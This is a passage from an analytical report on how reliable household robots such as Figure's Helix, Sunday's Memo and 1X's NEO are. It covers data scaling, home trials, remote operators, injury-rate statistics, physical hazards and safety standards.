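Getting from there to near-perfect performance would take far more data. The robot scored 0.933 on the mouse task with 32 pairs, and Lin and colleagues predicted that 0.99 would require 1,191. Those two points imply a power law with an exponent of about −0.53, so halving the shortfall from a perfect score takes nearly four times as many pairs. On the same curve, a score of 0.999 would take about 95,000. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, because the line was fitted to only six points, none beyond 32 pairs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that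 some error may remain however much data a developer collects.

### Tests in unseen homes in 2026

In September 2026, the American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten times as many as Physical Intelligence had used. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 blind trials, or 56 per cent. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. This is a much stricter measure than the π0.5 points. The figures are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody had independently reviewed them.

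Figure's experiment supports the finding that data from other sources matters. Figure first trained its new model, Helix 2.5, on Index, the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. With the same hardware and task data but no training on Index, the success rate was 9 per cent.

爱范儿 adds that Helix 2.5 did as well in the 30 unseen homes as its predecessor did in a single location where Figure collected training data. This resembles the result of the 104-location experiment. It also means that the earlier model failed nearly half its attempts in a place where its training data was collected.

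These success rates don't measure how long a robot can work without help, but they allow a rough estimate. In Figure's video, folding four towels took over five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). If every chore took five minutes and 44 per cent failed, someone would have to step in about once every 11 minutes of work.

Sunday, a Bay Area start-up, reported a far higher success rate on a narrower job. Its wheeled robot, Memo, folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with 99.1 per cent success. humanoid.guide's breakdown by garment shows seven failures in 785 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent range for the failure rate is 0.4 to 1.8 per cent. The range is wider for garments with fewer attempts. Memo folded all seven sleeveless tops, but a robot that fails on a third of such tops would still have about a 6 per cent chance of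 folding seven in a row.

Sunday also claims that a single additional example can teach its model a behaviour that carries over to unseen homes. Lin and colleagues recommended far more, 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, but their models had learned no movements beforehand, while Sunday's had already learned from people wearing gloves fitted with sensors. Both results would make sense if a model needs variety mainly in its early training and can then improve from repeated practice in one office.

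The evidence for Sunday's claim is still limited to laundry. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reports that Memo was learning to vacuum, tidy toys and make coffee, but did none of these reliably enough to meet the company's standard, which it calls a "Solve". This standard would require a company to state what its robot can do, where it was tested and how much extra training or human help it needs in each new setting. That is close to an operational design domain (ODD) for a chore, and it would make results like Figure's and Sunday's easier to compare.

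Results in simulation are similar. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained robots in up to 2,500 virtual kitchens on 365 tasks and found that more data and more varied tasks both improved later learning. Long chores remained difficult. Robots that learned new tasks also tended to get worse at old ones, so a household robot's earlier test results may not hold after an update.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots in these studies learned a few chores from hundreds or thousands of hours of data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the same approach will soon produce a robot that can do almost anything. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he compares robot data with the text used to train large language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read that text (van der Hoeven, *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive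 data gap*), and no comparable collection exists for robots.

Supporters of scale argue that more data has worked elsewhere. In a talk announcement, Penn Engineering's *CIS Seminar* (2025), Goldberg cites "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods fed with more data and computing power keep overtaking systems built on human expertise. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are among those who expect this approach to give humanoid robots broad skills within a few years.

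A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, roughly 8,800 times the 100,000 hours of recordings that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used to train a robot model in 2026. The gap looks more manageable if robots gather the data themselves, since 100,000 of them working eight hours a day would need about three years. Tesla gathered its ten billion miles this way, through customers who bought the cars and supervised them. But few people will buy a household robot that they have to watch all day.

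Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for a particular commercial job, then letting them collect data while they work, according to an abstract published by NYU. He has an interest in this approach because he is affiliated with Ambi Robotics. The approach fits the experience of robotaxis, which began in a few mapped districts.

One reply is that an hour of reading and an hour of robot work aren't comparable, so their ratio does not show how much data a robot needs. π0.5 got some of its knowledge of objects from web data, so it didn't have to learn what a funnel looks like from its own 400 hours. This is a good objection to the ratio but a weaker one to Goldberg's conclusion, because the successful tests involved chores that the robots had practised, and nobody has shown that a few hundred hours would be enough for cooking, repairs or looking after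 a sick person.

### Hours, episodes and homes

Totals for robot data are hard to compare because developers count different things:

| Collection | Amount | Places | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, mobile robots | about 400 hours | about 100 homes | Robots doing chores |
| Open X-Embodiment | over 1 million episodes | | 22 types of robot |
| RoboCasa365 | over 2,000 hours | 2,500 virtual kitchens | Simulated robots |
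| Sunday, navigation | over 10,000 hours | over 500 homes | Movement through rooms |
| Xiaomi, early training | 100,000 hours | over 1,700 scenarios | Hand-held grippers |
| Xiaomi, robots | over 7,200 hours | real homes | Robots tidying and sorting |

An episode is one recorded attempt, which could be a five-second grasp or a ten-minute clean-up. Xiaomi (2026) counts homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces as "scenarios", so its 1,700 scenarios are not all homes. Sunday's figures come from WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* and cover getting from the table to the dishwasher, but not necessarily loading it. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with a property owner that has over 100,000 residential units. Figure might record in these homes, but the total doesn't show how many it has recorded so far.

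Hours are the least informative unit of robot data if they all come from one place. Market Business News reports that Figure's robots worked about 1,250 hours in a BMW factory, moving over 90,000 metal parts. That is three times as many hours as the mobile-robot data used to train π0.5, but a robot would learn very little from them about making a bed.

Xiaomi found that its model's errors in predicting recorded movements fell steadily as the amount of data grew. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of error often doesn't match a robot's real performance, so they ran thousands of physical trials. A falling error is a reason to keep collecting data, but it is poor evidence that the robot is ready to work alone.

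### From average success to failures per day

Even success rates from physical trials can make a robot seem more dependable than it is. Suppose a household robot performs 200 actions a day, such as opening a drawer or picking up a cup, and each chore takes 20 actions. If failures are independent:

| Success per action | Failures | Days without any failure | Chores completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 6 a day | 0.2 per cent | 54 per cent |
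| 99 per cent | 2 a day | 13 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 in 5 days | 82 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 1 in 50 days | 98 per cent | 99.8 per cent |

At 99 per cent, the robot still fails twice a day. On these assumptions, Figure's 56 per cent for whole chores would correspond to just over 97 per cent per action, so a company could describe the same robot with either number. Sunday's 99.1 per cent is per garment, so Memo has about a 76 per cent chance of folding a load of 30 without a failure.

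A robot can also become more reliable by correcting its mistakes. In Figure's video, the robot missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. If a robot succeeds in 99 per cent of its actions and notices and corrects nine out of ten failures, a person needs to step in for only one action in a thousand, as with a robot that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Retrying can fix a missed grasp but not a broken glass, although both count equally as failures in a success rate.

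Actual failures are unlikely to be independent, because a robot that cannot grip a certain handle will fail every time it tries one. Testers therefore need enough homes as well as enough actions. By the failure-free calculation, about 3,000 actions without a failure would give testers 95 per cent confidence that the robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time. One robot could complete them in 15 days, but if it stayed in one home, the result would apply only to that home.

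The same reasoning applies to homes. Suppose a robot works in several randomly chosen homes and has no persistent problem in any of them:

| Homes without a persistent problem | Share of all homes that could still have one |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63 per cent |
| 30 | up to 10 per cent |
| 59 | up to 5 per cent |
| 299 | up to 1 per cent |

Testing in three homes, as in the π0.5 study, can show that a robot is able to work somewhere new, but it gives very little information about how many customers the robot would fail. Even the 299 homes would have to resemble those of future buyers. Sunday did much of its testing in employees' houses and holiday rentals, which probably contain fewer toddlers, pets and overfull cupboards than the average family home.

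## The 1X NEO and the removal of remote operators from home robots

A company can sell a household robot that fails at some chores if a person helps it remotely. 1X, a robotics company founded in Norway and now manufacturing in California, designed its humanoid robot NEO around this arrangement. NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. For chores NEO has not learned, its owner can book a 1X employee to guide it over the internet.

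### What NEO does alone

*NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch statement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), listed functions that NEO would perform from the first day, such as opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights. It also described NEO folding laundry and tidying. But 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives laundry as its example of a complex chore for which an owner might need an expert, and it promises early owners only "basic autonomy". SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* also reports that 1X blocks all cooking at first.

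When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch, it did nothing autonomously, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. In her account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), a person with a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot, which took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher. A remote operator can steer the arms but can do little to prevent a fall, because a robot on two legs needs corrections many times a second, which only software can make.

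In January 2026, 1X announced a new model that generates a short video of how a task should look and converts it into movements. SMARTmania reports that in the company's demonstrations NEO ironed a shirt, opened sliding doors and scrubbed a plate, but had trouble pouring. The model took 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement. In a press release, 1X claimed that it keeps its "composure amid rapid environmental shifts". That is hard to believe of the planning model alone, because a person walks about 17 metres in 12 seconds. A faster controller would have to deal with anyone who came into the room.

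The demonstrations show that NEO has done these chores at least once. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

### When an expert connects

1X's remote operators, whom it calls experts, are employees in the United States who see the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head. According to SMARTmania, the owner has to schedule a session and then admit the expert by voice or phone, and rings on the robot's head change colour while somebody is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. Owners can also act as untrained remote operators, steering NEO with a headset and an app.

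A 1X expert joins only for a booked session, unlike Uber's safety operator in Tempe, who was supposed to watch every mile. Nobody at 1X appears to watch NEO during the rest of its work, and the owner may be out, since 1X suggests scheduling chores and coming back to a cleaner home. So NEO does basic chores without supervision from the day it arrives, but 1X still has to remove the experts' help with harder ones.

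This also makes NEO's record harder to interpret than a car's. If experts do the difficult chores, NEO does mostly easy ones when it works alone. A low failure rate on those would not show that NEO could do the difficult ones.

### How many robots are in homes

1X began production at its factory in Hayward, California, in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) gives the factory's capacity as 10,000 robots in the first year and reports the company's claim that preorders filled that capacity within five days. But a preorder required only a $200 deposit. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a preorder secures a place on a waiting list, and the company does not promise when a customer will reach the front.

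The first robots went to internal testing, including in employees' homes. Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November 2026 in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, though 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised to put robots in homes that year. SMARTmania expected some American customers to get theirs before the year ended. By late 2026, then, some NEOs were in employees' homes and customers had few if any, but neither source gives a number.

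### No published criterion for ending the help

According to SMARTmania, 1X promises to need fewer experts as NEO learns. The launch statement says NEO's abilities will grow with every software update. Neither source mentions a success rate, a number of hours or any other condition that NEO must meet before it does a chore alone.

1X has a financial reason to reduce remote help. If 10,000 robots each worked four hours a day and experts guided a tenth of that work, the guidance would take 4,000 hours a day, or 500 people on eight-hour shifts. 1X aims to produce over 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and guiding 100,000 robots at the same rate would take 5,000 people. Low wages could weaken this incentive. Hindustan Times notes that some delivery companies have workers in poorer countries oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous vehicles, and that remote operation might by itself make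 robots worthwhile for certain jobs.

Expert sessions also supply training data. Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that people who buy NEO in 2026 accept a "social contract", because 1X can't improve the robot without data from their homes. SMARTmania reports that sharing is optional, however. A company that needs this data might keep experts connected longer than a chore requires, or it might hand a chore over to the robot too early because it needs the experts elsewhere. Customers couldn't detect either practice unless the company published a criterion for when a chore no longer needs an expert.

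Sunday's "Solve" standard is more specific because it would require companies to state how much human help their robots need in each new setting. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, describes how its factory robot AIR takes over tasks from a human operator. The operator controls AIR at the start of every job, and the robot learns from recordings of the operator's work until it can do the task itself, typically within a month. The operator then stays available for anything new. The company has not published a threshold for this handover, although it says its earlier two-armed system reached 98 per cent reliability on a cable-handling task for which the customer had required 90 per cent.

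### Three million hours in 75 days

1X could set the amount of data it must collect before removing NEO's remote operators. To show with 95 per cent confidence that NEO causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours of work, it would need about 3 million hours without one, by the failure-free calculation. If the factory's first 10,000 robots each worked four hours a day, roughly one battery charge, they would log 40,000 hours a day and reach that total in 75 days.

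This is much more practical than RAND's 275 million miles was for the test fleets of 2016, but still far beyond what humanoid robots have done. Gonzales (2026), in *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone*, reports that Agility's Digit robots have worked over 65,000 hours, mostly moving goods in warehouses and factories. Even if nobody was seriously hurt in that time, the upper limit on the injury rate would be 46 serious injuries per million hours.

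Even at one serious injury per million hours, a million robots working four hours a day would seriously injure about 1,460 people a year, although each robot would cause such an injury only once in 685 years on average. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) cites estimates that the first million humanoids could reach American homes within 5 to 15 years.

### Testing the count against a home

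The 3 million hours are hard to interpret until 1X decides what to count as exposure. A robot folding towels in an empty house can't hurt anyone at the time. If somebody is in the room for one hour in eight, only 375,000 of the hours were spent near people, and the upper limit for those is eight serious injuries per million hours. Miles measure exposure better for cars, because a car on a public road usually has other people near it.

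Injuries at home are also hard to count. Police attend many road crashes, and NHTSA collects reports on automated cars. If a robot scalds somebody or steps on a cat, only the family may know. Some harm comes later, as when a robot leaves a toy on the stairs and someone trips over it that evening. Waymo leaves crashes without contact out of its comparison, and the same rule at home would exclude that fall. If owners refuse to share data, 1X may never learn of their near misses.

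Finding a human benchmark is harder still. Time-use surveys and hospital records could together give a rough rate of injuries per hour of housework. But many of those injuries happen to the person doing the chore. When a robot irons a shirt, nobody can burn a hand holding the iron, so the comparison should count the injuries the robot prevents as well as those it causes.

1X could get around this by choosing at random which customers on the waiting list receive their robots first, then comparing injuries of every kind in their homes with those in homes still waiting. Suppose an average household has one injury every five years that needs a doctor. With 10,000 households in each group, each group would have about 410 such injuries over 75 days, enough to detect a change of roughly 14 per cent. The pre-order terms already let 1X vary the order of its invitations by location and by whether the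 customer is buying or renting, but neither is random, so the company would have to change its procedure.

The first homes NEO works in will not be typical either. Employees know what it can't do, and people who pay $20,000 for an unfinished robot probably have larger and tidier houses than most families. Both groups can also keep it out of the bathroom, so its record may contain little work on wet tiles.

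The system will change during the count, because 1X sells NEO on the promise that it will keep learning. The Next Web reports that the company also makes its own parts so that it can revise the hardware quickly. Adding robots doesn't help to test for wear, because after 75 days each of the 10,000 robots has worked only 300 hours. NEO's motors move its limbs through tendons, which 1X rates for two million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. To reach the lower figure in 300 hours, a tendon would have to take the heavier load every 11 seconds. A fleet could therefore complete 3 million hours before any tendon wore out. If a worn tendon later snapped, the robot could drop whatever it was carrying.

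Finally, driving is one activity with many variations, while a household robot's list of chores has no obvious end. The count would cover new chores badly or not at all:

| Part of the 3 million hours without a serious injury | Hours | Upper limit per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| All work | 3,000,000 | 1 |
| Work with a person in the room, if one hour in eight | 375,000 | 8 |
| Carrying hot drinks, if 0.1 per cent of the work | 3,000 | 1,000 |
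| Homes with a feature found in one home in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| A chore released after the count | 0 | None |

The fourth row could describe an open staircase, or a resident who can't get out of the way. Suppose the robot seriously injures someone once every 2,000 hours in such homes and never anywhere else. The fleet would meet the target, with 0.5 serious injuries per million hours, and would have a 22 per cent chance of completing the 3 million hours without one. Yet a family in one of these homes could expect a serious injury about every 16 months. Meeting a fleet-wide average wouldn't protect them, so 1X would have to ask about the staircase before delivery.

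### Children, stairs and hot water

Gulf News lists children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things that a household robot must work safely around. They differ in how they cause harm and in what a designer can do about it:

| Hazard | What could happen | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Children | A toddler runs up behind the robot or climbs on it | Sit down or freeze when a child comes near |
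| Pets | A cat sleeps in the laundry that the robot loads | Let a person start the machine |
| Stairs | The robot falls on somebody below | Keep it on one floor |
| Heat | It leaves an iron on a shirt, or spills a pan | Exclude the chore, or use appliances that switch themselves off |
| Liquids | Somebody slips on a spill that the robot did not notice | Lidded containers, and a check of the floor afterwards |
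| Unfamiliar objects | It throws away medicine or hands it to a child | Leave unknown objects alone and ask |

A child is the hardest of these to plan for. The hands of a robot as tall as NEO hang at about the height of a toddler's head, and a toddler may grab one. Hindustan Times describes a problem that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast": robots can practise a movement in simulation until they do it superbly, but they do it as if blindfolded, and an unexpected kerb or small child can make them fall. Developers can add random obstacles to the simulation, but they still have to anticipate a child hanging on to the robot's arm.

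Some of the safeguards conflict. Freezing when a child comes near is sensible if the robot is carrying towels, but not if it is on a staircase or holding a pan of boiling water. A car can often pull over, but a robot holding the pan has to find somewhere to put it down before it reaches anything like a minimal risk condition.

NEO's hands are submersible and its body is splash-proof, so it can wash dishes without damaging itself. These features don't prevent a person who walks into the kitchen from slipping on a wet floor.

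### Mistakes that a robot can correct

There is a good argument that household robots need less evidence than cars. A robot that folds a shirt badly can unfold it and start again, while a car at 40 mph can't take back a bad turn. The robot can also work slowly, pause when it is unsure and use little force. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, has argued that robots can recover from many of their mistakes. Robots can also learn from these mistakes, so a company can let one practise in a home long before it would let a car practise alone on a street. Agibot, a Chinese manufacturer quoted by Hindustan Times, expects data from the robots it sells to solve the industry's data shortage.

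The argument for letting robots learn from their mistakes is sound for towels and toys, but not for chores where the first mistake can cause harm, such as handling boiling water, knives or pills. In Embodied AI's press release, its chief executive, Francesco Stella, says that wrong actions by robots have "immediate and irreversible physical consequences", unlike a chatbot's errors, which a person can reject before acting on them. A company could therefore let a robot learn by trial and error when it folds laundry but not when it uses a kettle.

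A fall is irreversible too, and it can happen during any chore. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has stressed the danger of humanoids falling near people. If NEO toppled like a rigid pole of even density, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph. It would hit the head of an 85 cm tall toddler in its path at about 5 metres per second. A good controller would bend the knees to soften the fall, but only if it was still working.

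### Limits on mass, speed and force

Designers can limit this harm without waiting for any hours of use. A moving body carries an energy of half its mass times the square of its speed, so lowering the speed helps more than lowering the mass by the same proportion:

| Motion | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 kg robot vacuum cleaner | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 joules |
| NEO walking | 1.4 m/s | 29 joules |
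| NEO falling like a pole | 7 m/s at the head | about 250 joules |
| NEO running at its listed maximum | 6.2 m/s | about 580 joules |

Keeping NEO to walking speed would remove 95 per cent of the energy of a full-speed collision. Its hands can reach 8 metres per second, and slowing them to 1 metre per second would cut their kinetic energy by a factor of 64. The speed limit should be independent of the software that plans chores, because every update changes that software. A separate, simpler controller could enforce the limit, similar to the separate safety system that Zhao and colleagues suggested for cars.

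1X has also softened the impact. It wraps NEO in a flexible lattice and covers its joints so that they can't pinch fingers. The tendons let a person push an arm away, and the product page gives a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) below 250. Car crash tests use this measure, which combines the deceleration of the head with how long it lasts. For a constant deceleration of *a*, in multiples of gravity, lasting *t* seconds:

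HIC = *t* × *a*<sup>2.5</sup>

A blow that slows the head at 50 times gravity for a hundredth of a second scores 177, and one at 60 times gravity scores 279. American crash-test rules accept up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a one-year-old. NEO's figure is reassuring by comparison, but 1X does not say which collision it describes, and a tap from a slow hand would give a very different result from a falling robot. A laboratory could measure the effect of a fall in a few days by dropping a NEO on a child-sized dummy.

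Strength is harder to limit without making the robot less useful. Hindustan Times notes that a robot strong enough for heavy labour probably endangers people nearby, and Infobae argues that laundry and kitchen chores don't need such strength. NEO weighs 30 kg but can lift 70 kg, so its weight is a poor guide to how hard it can press or pull. Limits on the robot's body also don't remove the danger from objects it holds, such as a hot iron.

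### Why robot vacuum cleaners need no supervisor

Millions of people leave a robot vacuum cleaner running in an empty house. Its manufacturer needs no record of injury-free hours to justify this, because the machine is light, slow and close to the floor, and has no arms to pick up a knife. If it meets a situation it can't handle, it can stop where it is, and the worst result is usually a dirty floor or someone tripping over it.

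Stairs are the exception, since even a small machine can fall and hurt someone at the bottom. The manufacturer Dreame says robot vacuums have sensors on the underside that detect edges. Engineers can test these sensors on many steps in a laboratory, and the sensors work the same way in a house the manufacturer has never seen, although dirt or an unusual step could still make them fail.

Dreame still advises owners to supervise the first few runs, keep small fingers and loose hair away from the brushes, and clear up small toys. The design limits the harm but doesn't remove it, and the family does the remaining supervision for a short time. A humanoid can't fully copy this solution, because people want it for the arms and reach that a vacuum cleaner lacks. AIR applies it in part. Embodied AI put the motors in the robot's torso to keep the arms light, and gave it wheels because they are more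 stable on a flat factory floor. A household robot on a wide wheeled base would be less likely to topple, but it couldn't climb stairs and would still need sensors to stop it from rolling down them.

### Releasing one chore at a time

A company can keep experts for some chores and withdraw them from others, starting where a mistake does the least harm. 1X already does something similar by blocking cooking, but it has no public rule for moving a chore from one group to the other.

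For carrying drinks, such a rule could start with cold water. If the robots complete about 3,000 trips without a spill, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they spill less than once in 1,000 trips. Twenty robots in different homes, each making 30 trips a day, would complete 3,000 trips in five days, though the company would want to test in more homes in case some have a persistent problem.

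That might be enough evidence to let the robot serve cold drinks without a remote operator. A family that asks for five hot drinks a day could still have a spill every 200 days, which is too often with a toddler in the house. The company could collect ten times as much evidence, but a cup with a tight lid would protect the toddler sooner.

The release would also have to specify conditions, as an operational design domain does for a car. "Carry a drink" might mean a lidded cup, one floor, a clear path and no child in the room. The robot must then recognise when a condition no longer holds, just as a car must detect when rain has become too heavy. NEO's owners call an expert for a chore that it "doesn't know". A familiar chore in an unfamiliar situation is harder to handle, such as a load of laundry with a cat in it.

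Robots that learn new tasks can get worse at old ones, as happened in the RoboCasa365 simulations, so the company would need to repeat its tests for every released chore before each update. Cold-water trips make that practical, whereas another 3 million hours in customers' homes would take the fleet 75 days each time.

### Standards for robots that can fall

International standards mostly take the same approach of limiting harm by design. ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that do tasks around the home. Manufacturers following it identify hazards and reduce them by design where possible, then with protective devices, and rely on warnings only for what remains. ISO later began revising it to cover service robots more generally. A manufacturer can follow such a standard before selling any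 robots, but the robot's safety still depends on how many hazards its engineers think of.

Embodied AI designed AIR for contact with people under ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people. The specification limits the force and pressure on different parts of the body. These limits are meant for trained adults at work and would need to be lower for a two-year-old.

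Older standards did not anticipate robots that balance. Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safer, but it makes a two-legged robot collapse. In 2025, ISO started work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep themselves upright. It could help a company decide how a humanoid should stop, sit or fall, but a home cannot keep visitors at a distance as a factory can. Market Business News reports that BMW put up additional barriers and partitions for its trial of Figure's humanoid.

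1X names no robot safety standard on NEO's product page. The company plans to sell outside the United States from 2027. To sell in the European Union, it would have to comply with the Machinery Regulation and the General Product Safety Regulation. According to The Next Web, Europe's robotics industry presents these and other laws as an advantage because they make legal risks predictable.
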